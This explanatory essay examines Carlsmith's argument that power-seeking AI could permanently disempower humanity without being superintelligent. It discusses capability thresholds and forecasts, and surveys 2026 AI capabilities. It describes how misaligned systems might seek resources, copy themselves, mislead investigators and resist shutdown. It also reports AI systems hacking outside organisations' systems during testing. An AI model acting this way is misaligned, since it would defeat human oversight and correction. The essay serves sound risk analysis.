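# How Power-Seeking Risk Reports Argue for Human Disempowerment Without Assuming Superintelligence

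## The six-premise argument and its terms

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that AI systems will gain and keep power their makers never meant them to have, leaving humanity permanently unable to steer its own future. Writers have often assumed that such an AI would be superintelligent, meaning that it would far exceed human thinking in virtually every field. Some writers argue for concern without that assumption. They start with systems that plan, understand what power is good for, and outperform the best people at some important kinds of work, and then ask whether failures by many such systems could add up to the same loss.

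The main argument of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, where, according to Forethought's biography *Joe Carlsmith*, he works on the constitution for its Claude models.

Carlsmith released the report as an open draft in April 2021 and asked for comments. In his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he described it as part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project and said the views were his own, not the institution's. He later cut the text to less than half its length for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), as he explained in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from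 power-seeking AI* (2023).

Carlsmith split the argument into premises to make disagreement easier to locate. A bare claim that the risk from AI is "significant" gives a sceptic nothing specific to dispute. With six premises, each assigned a probability, the sceptic can accept that dangerous systems will exist but deny, for example, that anyone will release them. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith described his aim as humble. He wanted to state and weigh an existing argument that he and others took seriously, and on which people were already spending a great deal.

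### The premises

The argument covers the years up to 2070. Carlsmith chose that date so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted, and the main reasoning does not need a deadline. In plain words, the premises are these:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build "APS systems". The letters stand for advanced, planning and strategically aware: the systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining or keeping power would lead to.
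2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build APS systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and will together do enormous harm: say, more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. This is the high-impact failure premise.
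5. Some of these bids for power will grow until, taken together, they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. This is the disempowerment premise.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

"Incentives" in premise 2 is easy to misread because Carlsmith uses the word broadly. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table uses flammable wood, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would happily pay more for fire-resistant ones. Likewise, developers could have incentives to build APS systems without wanting the planning or the strategic awareness, if the cheapest way to make a useful product happened to produce both.

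Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with the difficulty of building misaligned ones that still seem worth deploying. Alignment could be very hard and still cause little trouble if unsafe systems were plainly useless. For example, nobody would make money from a cleaning robot that kills the customer's cat. Carlsmith worries about systems that do valuable work and behave well in testing, but would seek power later in a situation the tests did not cover.

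Each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose a commuter's first train runs late one day in five, and that on those late days she misses her connection half the time. The probability of a missed connection given a late train is one half. The probability of both together is a fifth of a half, or one in ten:

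P(late and missed) = P(late) × P(missed | late)

The upright bar reads "given". A longer chain works in the same way, so the probability that all six premises hold is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

This changes what a reader has to imagine at each step. To judge premise 5, the reader has to picture a world in which people have already built APS systems, found them hard to align, deployed some dangerous ones anyway and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. One person could think that world very unlikely but still believe humanity would probably lose control in it. Another could expect the damage but trust people to stop it there. Their overall estimates might be the same, and their disagreement would be visible only in their estimates for each premise.

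### Misalignment and its degrees

Premises 3 and 4 depend on distinguishing misaligned behaviour from incompetence. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned only when it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. A system built to make money on the stock market might lose money because it wrongly predicted that a share price would rise. Nobody intended the loss, but the behaviour isn't misaligned, because the system was pursuing the goal its designers intended and did it badly. Misaligned behaviour tends to look competent, more like an employee skilfully stealing from the company than one giving a poor presentation.

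The standard for alignment here is what the designers intended, whether or not it is moral. In one of Carlsmith's footnotes, Bob wants only to maximise paper clips and builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob, even if Fred's efforts backfire and kill him.

Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to tell whether a failure comes from a system's objectives or from some other defect. He is also unsure how to classify cases where a developer thinks a system is quite likely to grab power and releases it anyway. He counts the power grab as unintended, but concedes that this choice "isn't particularly principled". The choice matters because it lets premise 4 cover reckless releases as well as honest mistakes.

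Carlsmith defines two levels of alignment. A fully aligned system would not behave in misaligned ways on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. "Inputs" here means information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as a text prompt for GPT-3, the language model Carlsmith often used as an example in 2021. Direct tampering with a system's internals does not count as an input. He compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which need not withstand arbitrary brain surgery. A practically aligned system only has to avoid misaligned behavior on the inputs it will in fact receive.

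Both terms have a narrower version with the prefix "PS", for power-seeking. For example, an AI system running an electrical grid might have faulty objectives that lead it to send electricity only to town A in certain storms, when its designers want it to supply both towns A and B. This behavior is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but the system does not try to break into extra computers or stop the operators from removing it. It is therefore practically PS-aligned even though it is not practically aligned, because practical PS-alignment requires only that a system not engage in misaligned power-seeking on the inputs it actually receives.

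Premises 3 and 4 concern practical PS-alignment, which depends on a system's circumstances as much as on the system itself. Carlsmith divides the work of securing it into two steps. Designers first make sure that the system's objectives lead to no misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, X. They and others then have to keep the system from receiving any input outside X. The narrower X is, the more practical PS-alignment depends on this second step.

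A system could therefore be disposed to seize power if given the chance and still be practically PS-aligned because the chance never comes. People often manage one another this way. Someone who hires a contractor interested only in his own earnings pays him for the job, keeps him away from the company bank account and relies on the law to deter other misconduct. This works less well if the contractor is an excellent hacker, and Carlsmith expects the same problem with AI systems as their abilities grow.

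A system is deployed when it leaves development and testing for a position of real influence on the world. It can have this influence through people, as when staff carry out its instructions. Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, though he notes that it can happen gradually, through many decisions that each give a system somewhat more influence. He also allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence that nobody decided to give it.

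### Why power-seeking, and why its success would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money, computing resources, infrastructure and influence over people. Because power is so widely useful, he expects capable planners with faulty objectives to have reasons to seek it. He singles out this form of misbehaviour because a system that seeks power may resist people's attempts to correct it.

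Most technological accidents are passive. In a March 2022 lecture for Harvard Effective Altruism, Carlsmith pointed out that a crashed plane stays where it is. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it doesn't aim to spread or work against the people cleaning it up. An AI system that seeks power might copy itself, mislead the people investigating it or resist their attempts to shut it off, and it might do so more skillfully than they could. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to this, but they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

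Carlsmith argues that a system that does not seek more power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and will not fight to keep its position when people step in. He therefore finds it much harder to see how people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it threatened everything. This is a good reason to study power-seeking first, but it gives less assurance that passive harms always stay manageable. Climate change does not resist human intervention, yet Carlsmith himself cites it as a problem that people have understood for decades and failed to solve.

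Carlsmith bases his definition of the catastrophe in premise 6 on the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith defines it more loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which human civilisation could realistically develop. Extinction would qualify, but so could a future in which people survive with no say in what happens.

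Premise 6 is separate from premise 5 because someone can accept that AI systems will disempower humanity but deny that this would be a catastrophe. They might expect sufficiently intelligent minds to converge on good objectives, or think that the AI systems' own lives would have great value. Ord's definition allows for this view because it extends "humanity" to new kinds of moral agents that humans might create. Carlsmith doubts that such minds would converge on good objectives, but he does not assume that humans should always hold power. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right. He objects to AI systems forcing that outcome on people who have lost control of them.

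### What the argument leaves out

Carlsmith's estimate does not cover scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people. The six premises exclude a government using perfectly obedient AI systems to make itself impossible to remove, even if the result were terrible. They also exclude catastrophes caused by misaligned systems that never sought power. The overall probability of an AI-related catastrophe could therefore be high even if the probability of the scenario in this argument is low.

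Carlsmith also leaves out two assumptions that many people associate with the subject, a rapid rise in capabilities and a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to take over the world despite opposition. Both appear in his summary of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a chain of steps without numbers that he wrote in reply to a reader under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In that summary, superintelligence arrives eventually; capabilities may shoot up quickly when it does; the first superintelligence then probably gains a decisive strategic advantage; alignment is tricky, and misaligned systems seek power. Carlsmith does not rule out the rapid rise or the decisive advantage, and he thinks they could make an important difference to the danger. But he holds that serious risk can arise without them, because humanity could lose its power to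 many competing AI systems of similar strength as well as to a single one.

The premises also don't mention superintelligence. Whether the argument can do without it depends mainly on premises 1 and 5. Premise 1 sets how capable a system must be to count, and Carlsmith deliberately set that bar low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening alone, or even in aggregate. The low bar makes premise 1 easier to satisfy but premise 5 harder to support. Premise 5 requires systems that may fall well short of superintelligence to go from causing a trillion dollars of damage to holding permanent power over nearly everyone, while people are trying to stop them.

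## How capable a system must be to count

Premise 1 is about when people will be able to build APS systems, so its probability depends on how capable a system must be to qualify. Carlsmith requires "advanced capability", which means outperforming the best humans at some kinds of work that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or manipulation, and strategy in business, politics and war. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together, but it must be able to automate the tasks almost fully.

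### The parts of the definition

"The best humans" sets a high standard for each task. A system that writes better code than most programmers does not meet the standard for programming if the top programmers are still better. The wording suggests a comparison with individuals, and Carlsmith warns that outperforming individuals is different from outperforming groups. A system could be far better than the best individual workers and still do worse than the best teams using the best technology. For example, it might be a better chemist than anyone alive and still discover fewer drugs than a company with thousands of chemists and its own laboratories.

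The phrase "some set of tasks" means that a system need not be broadly capable. A system that hacked better than anyone alive could qualify even if it were very bad at running an election campaign. Carlsmith does not say how many tasks the set must contain. Read literally, the phrase allows a single task, provided it brings enough power. Chess would not qualify, because computers have beaten the best human players for decades without giving anyone that much power.

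Carlsmith admits that "power in today's world" is imprecise, because changes in society and technology can alter which skills bring power. Suppose AI made expert hacking widely available, and every bank used it to find and fix its own weaknesses. Hacking skills that would have emptied accounts in 2021 might then achieve very little.

The near-full automation clause excludes tools that make people much better at their jobs but leave an essential part of the work to them. A biologist with an AI assistant might outperform every biologist without one, but the assistant alone would not qualify. Carlsmith counts organisations made up mainly of people, such as companies and nations, as human, so a company that uses excellent software still does not count as an AI system. The clause matters for the later premises because people can stop a system that depends on their help by refusing to help.

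The definition is easier to meet because it allows many smaller systems to count together. One program might search code for flaws, another write attacks and a third choose targets. None could run an operation alone, but together they might outperform any human hacker. Similarly, a model no better than an average office worker could not outperform the best humans by itself, but a million copies might if they worked around the clock and shared their results.

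### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

Carlsmith thinks AI could threaten humanity without reaching "human-level AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence". People use "human-level AI" in at least three senses:

- a single system that is, in some general way, as intelligent as a human;
- a single system that can do anything a given human can do, whether that human is average or the best;
- a level of automation at which machines, without help, can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

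The world could reach human-level automation without any single program that can do everything one person can. For example, a thousand separate programs might together replace every accountant, surgeon and taxi driver.

"AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, is no more definite. Some writers use it as another name for human-level AI. Others mean a humanlike ability to learn, or a particular way of building systems. Carlsmith jokes that it sometimes just means "the big AI thing". He also objects that the common contrast between AGI and "narrow AI" confuses a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. A system might perform every task superbly even though it needed an enormous amount of training to learn each one.

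Bostrom's "superintelligence", which far exceeds human thinking in virtually every field, is a clearer standard. Carlsmith's is lower, because his systems need to outperform the best humans only on some tasks, and by any margin. A system slightly better than the best virologists, but worse than most teenagers at everything else, could have advanced capabilities without being close to superintelligent.

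Carlsmith also considers "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 by its effects, as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI systems that disempowered humanity would certainly meet this definition. But Carlsmith is trying to forecast disempowerment, so he needs a starting condition based on what the systems can do.

Of the more precise thresholds, he prefers the automation sense of human-level AI, in which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people. But he does not adopt it, because he thinks the danger could arise earlier. He tells readers who want a more exact definition to use one, since his discussion "doesn't depend heavily on the details". This advice is reasonable for someone thinking about why a system might seek power, but less convincing for someone assigning probabilities.

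Carlsmith cites a survey that shows how much wording can matter, since experts' estimates differed severalfold between two similar descriptions of automation. In 2017, experts were asked how likely it was that by 2066 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median probability was more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the form of the question. Asked about the "full automation of labor" by the same year, they gave 3% or 10%. Carlsmith calls the answers inconsistent and gives the exact figures little weight.

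### The cost of a low bar

Any capability threshold can include harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. Using a necessary condition for danger, which every dangerous system meets, risks the first error. Using a sufficient condition, which only dangerous systems meet, risks the second. Similarly, a doctor who tests every patient with a lasting cough for tuberculosis will miss few cases but will also test many people who have nothing worse than a cold. Testing only patients who are coughing blood would waste fewer tests but miss more cases.

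Carlsmith chose a capability threshold that errs towards being necessary rather than sufficient. He says he has yet to hear of a good threshold that is both, and he doubts that one exists. His definition therefore includes some fairly harmless systems, and he asks readers to remember this when they assign their probabilities.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents Carlsmith's premises alongside its own looser claims, which refer only to "some capable AI systems". This wording avoids arguments about exactly how capable a system must be, but it also makes the claims harder to forecast, because two people can agree that "capable" systems will arrive by 2070 while imagining very different machines.

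An example with invented numbers shows how the bar affects the argument. Imagine 100 ways in which the years to 2070 might go. In 90 of them, people become able to build systems that meet a low bar, such as outperforming the best humans at a few important tasks. In 50 of those 90, people can also build systems that meet a high bar, such as doing nearly all work better and more cheaply than humans. Suppose humanity loses control in 15 of the 50 futures with the stronger systems, and in 3 of the 40 futures where only the weaker ones exist. Leaving out the premises in between, the two thresholds give these results:

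| | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Futures in which people can build such systems | 90 | 50 |
| Of those, futures in which humanity loses control | 18 | 15 |
| Probability that such systems become feasible | 90% | 50% |
| Probability of losing control, given that they do | 20% | 30% |
| Probability of both | 18% | 15% |

Lowering the bar increases the first probability and reduces the second. The advantage of a low bar, which errs towards a necessary condition, is that it includes the three futures a high bar leaves out, in which weaker systems are enough to cause the loss.

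A forecaster might mistakenly change the bar halfway through, using the low bar to judge whether the systems are feasible and then picturing the stronger systems when judging whether humanity loses control. This would give 90% × 30%, or 27%, when the correct answer in this invented example is 18%. The opposite mistake would give 50% × 20%, or 10%.

In Carlsmith's full argument, a forecaster who lowers the capability bar should expect to lower the probability of premise 4 as well as that of the disempowerment premise. Premise 4 requires misaligned systems to have already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, which would exclude many of the futures in which qualifying systems are too weak to matter. For the disempowerment premise, the forecaster should then ask whether systems that caused that much damage could go on to take permanent control.

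Forecasts can differ widely depending on the capability threshold. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, reviewed Carlsmith's argument and gave an 80% probability to APS systems being feasible by 2070, but only 40% to AGI by then. Carlsmith notes that the figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he leaves open whether the difference in definitions justifies so large a gap.

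If anything that counts as AGI would also count as an APS system, these figures imply that at least half of the futures with APS systems have no AGI by 2070. Anyone who accepts both figures should therefore think carefully about weaker systems when judging the disempowerment premise. The gap is more striking because APS systems must also plan and understand power, which should make them less likely. The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap, as in the 2017 survey.

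### Agents "much more intelligent than humans"

Before defining APS systems, Carlsmith describes a broader view that he thinks underlies much of the concern about AI. On this view, intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for changing the world, so building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". By intelligence he means a loose group of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and reasoning.

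The definition of advanced capability requires much less than superintelligence. A system could be better than anyone alive at breaking into computers without being much more intelligent than humans in general. A reader who is frightened by the idea of superintelligence could easily carry that fear over to the weaker systems in premise 1, which is the same mistake as changing the required level of capability partway through the argument.

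Carlsmith concedes part of this point in a footnote, saying that the picture may require "fuller automation of human cognitive abilities" than his definition implies. He adds there that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies. Individual intelligence may therefore explain less of humanity's dominance than people assume. Elsewhere, Carlsmith observes that a single human, alone and uneducated, would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

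If culture and cooperation account for much of human power, then a system that outperforms the best individuals has not yet matched what made humanity powerful. Carlsmith replies that AI systems can also form groups and use technology. He adds that human abilities limit today's corporations and human values guide them, which would not be true in the same way of a corporation without humans. This reply is good for systems that can run a whole organisation, but weaker for a system that excels at one or two tasks and needs people for everything else, so the footnote's concession still stands.

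### Soares's rival concept

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, set the threshold by what a system's thinking could achieve. He described the systems worth worrying about as those capable of "long and deep cognitive chains, sufficient for accessing the Scary Stuff". His main example of the Scary Stuff is a microscopic machine that spreads into every human bloodstream and then kills everyone at once.

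Soares thinks the main obstacle to building such machines is the thinking required. Living cells already contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and he expects that a mind could understand proteins well enough to put them to new uses. It could get money anonymously over the internet and hire people to do the laboratory work. On this view, a system that can design such a machine is a much greater concern than one that makes a fortune on the stock market.

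He also expects abilities to arrive in jumps. In his view, getting 90% of the way to understanding how such a machine would behave does not produce a machine with 90% of the effect. He says 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers would let him do things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds would not.

Carlsmith doubted the comparison with aeroplanes. The first ones flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time before any could cross the Atlantic, so planes improved gradually despite the difference between flying and not flying. He found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing, and thought it plausible that a model ten times larger than another might think much better. Soares answered that being most of the way to the design would let people do "a lot of cool things", but would not get them most of the way to saving the world.

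Carlsmith asked what the "scary stuff" included besides nanotechnology. He agreed that nanotechnology and biotechnology seemed uniquely frightening, especially alongside nearly unlimited hacking ability. Without them, he found it harder to tell a convincing story in which one AI system takes over the world through persuasion, economic productivity or conventional weapons. This concession is significant because persuasion and strategy are both on his own list of tasks. It weakens his argument less than it would weaken Soares's, since Carlsmith's disempowerment premise allows many systems to cause the loss together.

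Carlsmith also rejected one part of the rival definition. Soares wanted "AI systems" to suggest something like an alien mind, and to exclude a computer simulation of a human brain. Carlsmith wanted the definition to leave open whether the systems would turn out to be aligned, so he did not want it to exclude systems that act as an extension of a human's will. He thought a simulated human brain could be misaligned, and that a perfect butler could have an alien mind.

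Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about how much time will pass between weak and strong systems. Soares gave the feasibility premise about 85%, against Carlsmith's 65%, even though he had a more capable kind of system in mind, which should lower the estimate. His estimate was still high because he expected strong systems soon after the early signs. He thought really good computer programming and theorem proving were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". Carlsmith questioned this because it seemed to assume that machines would take over human mental work almost all at once. He could equally imagine them handling short tasks much earlier than long ones.

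If Soares is right, it hardly matters where a forecaster sets the capability threshold, because few futures would stop between the low threshold and the high one. The 40 that do so in the invented example would shrink to almost none. The choice matters a great deal if progress is gradual and uneven, because the world could spend years with systems that beat the best humans at some tasks and fail at others.

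### AI in December 2026

So far, progress has been very uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where people can easily verify success and on open-ended tasks. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, but a scientist has no quick way to check whether a question was worth asking. Carlsmith's list includes both kinds of work.

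The strongest case that AI can do superhuman research comes from mathematics. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) describes how an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check. Few other sciences have such a clear test of success.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that has no such check. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to AI models, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

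The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after trying them on small datasets that the agents had picked by hand or made up. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

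Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results don't establish what AI can do in December.

More recent evidence supports this. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one test, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

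Near-full automation is further off than superhuman performance on selected problems. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy new systems. In November, OpenAI's figures showed that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). At this level, AI can speed up research a great deal but does not come close to replacing the researchers.

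Software engineering is more automated than research, though results vary widely by task. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues needed no help with their software engineering. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Carlsmith's engineering category also covers more than software. He gives designing a component of a particle collider as an example of the planning he has in mind, and a system that writes excellent code may know little about how metal behaves under stress. The best-humans clause is therefore plausible for some software work but unproven for engineering as a whole.

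AI systems come closest to meeting the definition in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding weaknesses in software from developing exploits, which are ways to use a known weakness to break in.

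Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them on exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Its advantage at finding weaknesses was less clear. Organisations reported many more flaws after they got the model, but they had also started spending much more on looking for them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. The maintainers of curl, a widely audited code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it.

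Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding weaknesses. That falls short of the word "outperforms" in Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability, unless speed counts. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the latest models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points) in under three weeks. Carlsmith's definition does not say whether equally good work at a much higher speed would qualify, though his stricter threshold mentions cost, and the speed would certainly help a real attacker.

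Whether AI can automate hacking almost fully is also disputed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that a newer version then became the first model to complete all of the institute's simulations. But it did not do so reliably. According to Epoch AI, it completed one simulation in three of ten attempts.

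Early users still found human experts important. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggested in May that the next phase of AI-powered security might depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the models and check their work. Autonomous hacking became harder to dismiss over the summer, when, Taylor notes, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organisations' systems during testing. These incidents show that AI can hack real systems as well as simulated ones, but not that it can replace the best hacking teams.

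**Strategy and persuasion.** The best-humans clause remains unproven for these two tasks, which are the hardest to assess. Nobody can rerun an election with a different strategist, and a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. METR's finding on philosophical arguments is only loosely relevant, because a system that judges arguments poorly can still be persuasive. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply here because success is vague or slow to appear.

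Developers already combine many AI systems into one, as one clause allows, and hacking clearly brings power in today's world. AI meets the best-humans clause in parts of mathematics, and meets it or very nearly does in developing exploits. The main dispute is over near-full automation. AI does not meet that clause for research as a whole, and whether it does for hacking depends on how much human direction "almost fully" permits.

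Someone who thinks that hacking ability alone counts as advanced capability could reasonably say that it has arrived, more than forty years before Carlsmith's deadline. This would make premise 1 easier to accept, although the systems would still have to meet the other two conditions. That person would also have to judge the disempowerment premise with systems like Mythos in mind, which are unreliable and need human help. Someone who instead pictures a system that can do all scientific research without people is using a higher bar, and should not say that AI has already reached it.

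## Planning and strategic awareness as conditions for seeking power

Skill alone gives a system no reason to seek power. A program that outperformed every living virologist might answer questions about viruses and do nothing else. A system that also has the other two properties in the APS definition, agentic planning and strategic awareness, could have such a reason, because it can work out that power would help it achieve its objectives.

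The idea behind both conditions is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different goals have reason to seek the same means. Nick Bostrom, building on work by Steve Omohundro, listed several, including survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and protection against changes to one's goals. For example, a system that runs a railway and a system that proves theorems could both do more with extra computers, and both would have to stay switched on to pursue their goals.

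Carlsmith applies the thesis to APS systems that misbehave because they plan strategically for the wrong objectives. He argues that, by default, we should expect such a system to seek power on some inputs in ways its designers did not intend. He presents this as an empirical claim, so it could be false.

### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith has in mind ordinary human forethought, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco or working out how to fell a tree safely. The planner has some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, and it chooses actions whose outcomes score well by its own criteria. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is more like a reflex than planning.

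People dispute whether human minds work this way. Carlsmith avoids the dispute by requiring only that the description fit well enough to predict behaviour. If an airline cancels a traveller's flight to San Francisco, we expect her to look for another flight or a train, because we think she is trying to get there and knows how people do it. That prediction is good whatever her neurons are doing. A machine counts as a planner if we can predict its behaviour in this way, however its code works.

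A system can meet this standard without many of the traits people associate with dangerous AI. It doesn't need an explicit objective function (a formula for scoring outcomes) or to maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability). It also doesn't need to plan all the time, keep the same objectives in every situation, modify itself or go on learning after training. A system that plans how to win a single game and then stops can qualify. So can a system that only answers questions, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is planning.

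A system that plans can have short-term goals, but it then has less reason to deceive people or gather resources, since doing so often helps only later. Carlsmith doubts that developers will build only such systems. People want to automate long jobs, such as running a factory, and training on tasks with many steps seems likely to produce longer-term goals.

By this standard, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo is an agentic planner, and so is its successor MuZero, which learns a model of each game it plays. Thermostats and forest fires are not agentic planners, because they do nothing close to planning with a model of the world.

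Carlsmith found other systems harder to classify. AlphaStar carries out complex strategies in the video game StarCraft, but he could not tell whether it represents their long-term consequences. He was also unsure about GPT-3. It could write out a business plan, but writing a plan counts as agentic planning only if the system does it to choose actions that promote its objectives. GPT-3 might also have planned internally while choosing its words, but its text alone would not show whether it had.

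### Strategic awareness

A planner has strategic awareness if its models can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the world. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use this knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thought that the self-driving cars of 2021 lacked it too, because although they planned routes and predicted traffic, their models of the world were too narrow.

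*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* uses "situational awareness" to mean a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. This differs from strategic awareness, because a system could know both facts without understanding how money is useful.

Some of the people Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's draft found this condition unclear. The forecaster Eli Lifland wanted a better account of strategic awareness. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, wanted to know how broad it has to be. The definition sets no minimum breadth. A trading program's model of the world might include the fact that more money would let it make larger trades, which is a kind of power, but nothing about courts, armies or off switches.

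Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought this condition mattered a great deal. He thought the long-range planning involved would be much harder to build than a language model of human ability. He therefore expected APS systems to arrive later than other very capable AI, when people would have more experience and better tools for aligning them. He was thinking especially of deception, which would require a system to appear harmless through extensive testing and years of use. He also found the line between the two conditions unclear.

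Carlsmith replied that agentic planning means using models of the world to pursue objectives, whereas strategic awareness is about how sophisticated those models are. He agreed that the planning would probably have to be sophisticated, and said he was forecasting something more advanced than human-level language models.

On these definitions, the difficulty Aschenbrenner describes lies mostly in planning. A system doesn't need long-range plans to know that people can switch it off, since plenty of ordinary writing mentions it. Carlsmith notes that training a system on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation. A system could therefore gain this knowledge early and become able to act on it over months or years only much later. Aschenbrenner may be right that fully capable APS systems will come late, but a lack of strategic awareness probably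 won't be the reason.

### The automated chief executive

An APS system can consist of parts that are not APS systems. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One module generates plans. Another predicts how much each plan would earn in the long run, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider it legal and ethical. A fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems.

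The engineers designed the whole system to maximise the company's earnings within the law, though none of these modules has that goal on its own. The second, for example, only makes forecasts. Together, the modules choose actions for their expected effect on earnings and then carry them out, so the system as a whole has agentic planning and strategic awareness.

The example supports premise 2, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith accepts this premise mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful for running companies, experiments and military campaigns. A developer who is wary of building a single planning agent might still assemble one from parts. Carlsmith is more cautious about saying which tasks require these abilities, because he thinks people have often been wrong when they assumed that AI would need the same abilities as humans to do a task.

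A modular system could also let human judges replace the third module and veto plans themselves. Carlsmith thinks this could be a useful check, although companies may come under pressure to remove it as humans become the slowest part of the system.

In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote that the difference between one unified system and a large network of systems might be extremely important. Thousands of people with different skills have worked on the International Space Station, and AI systems might divide up work similarly. If so, institutions may be a better comparison than human psychology, and misalignment may come more from how engineers connect the systems than from how they train each one. Keeping people involved would then be a more promising safeguard.

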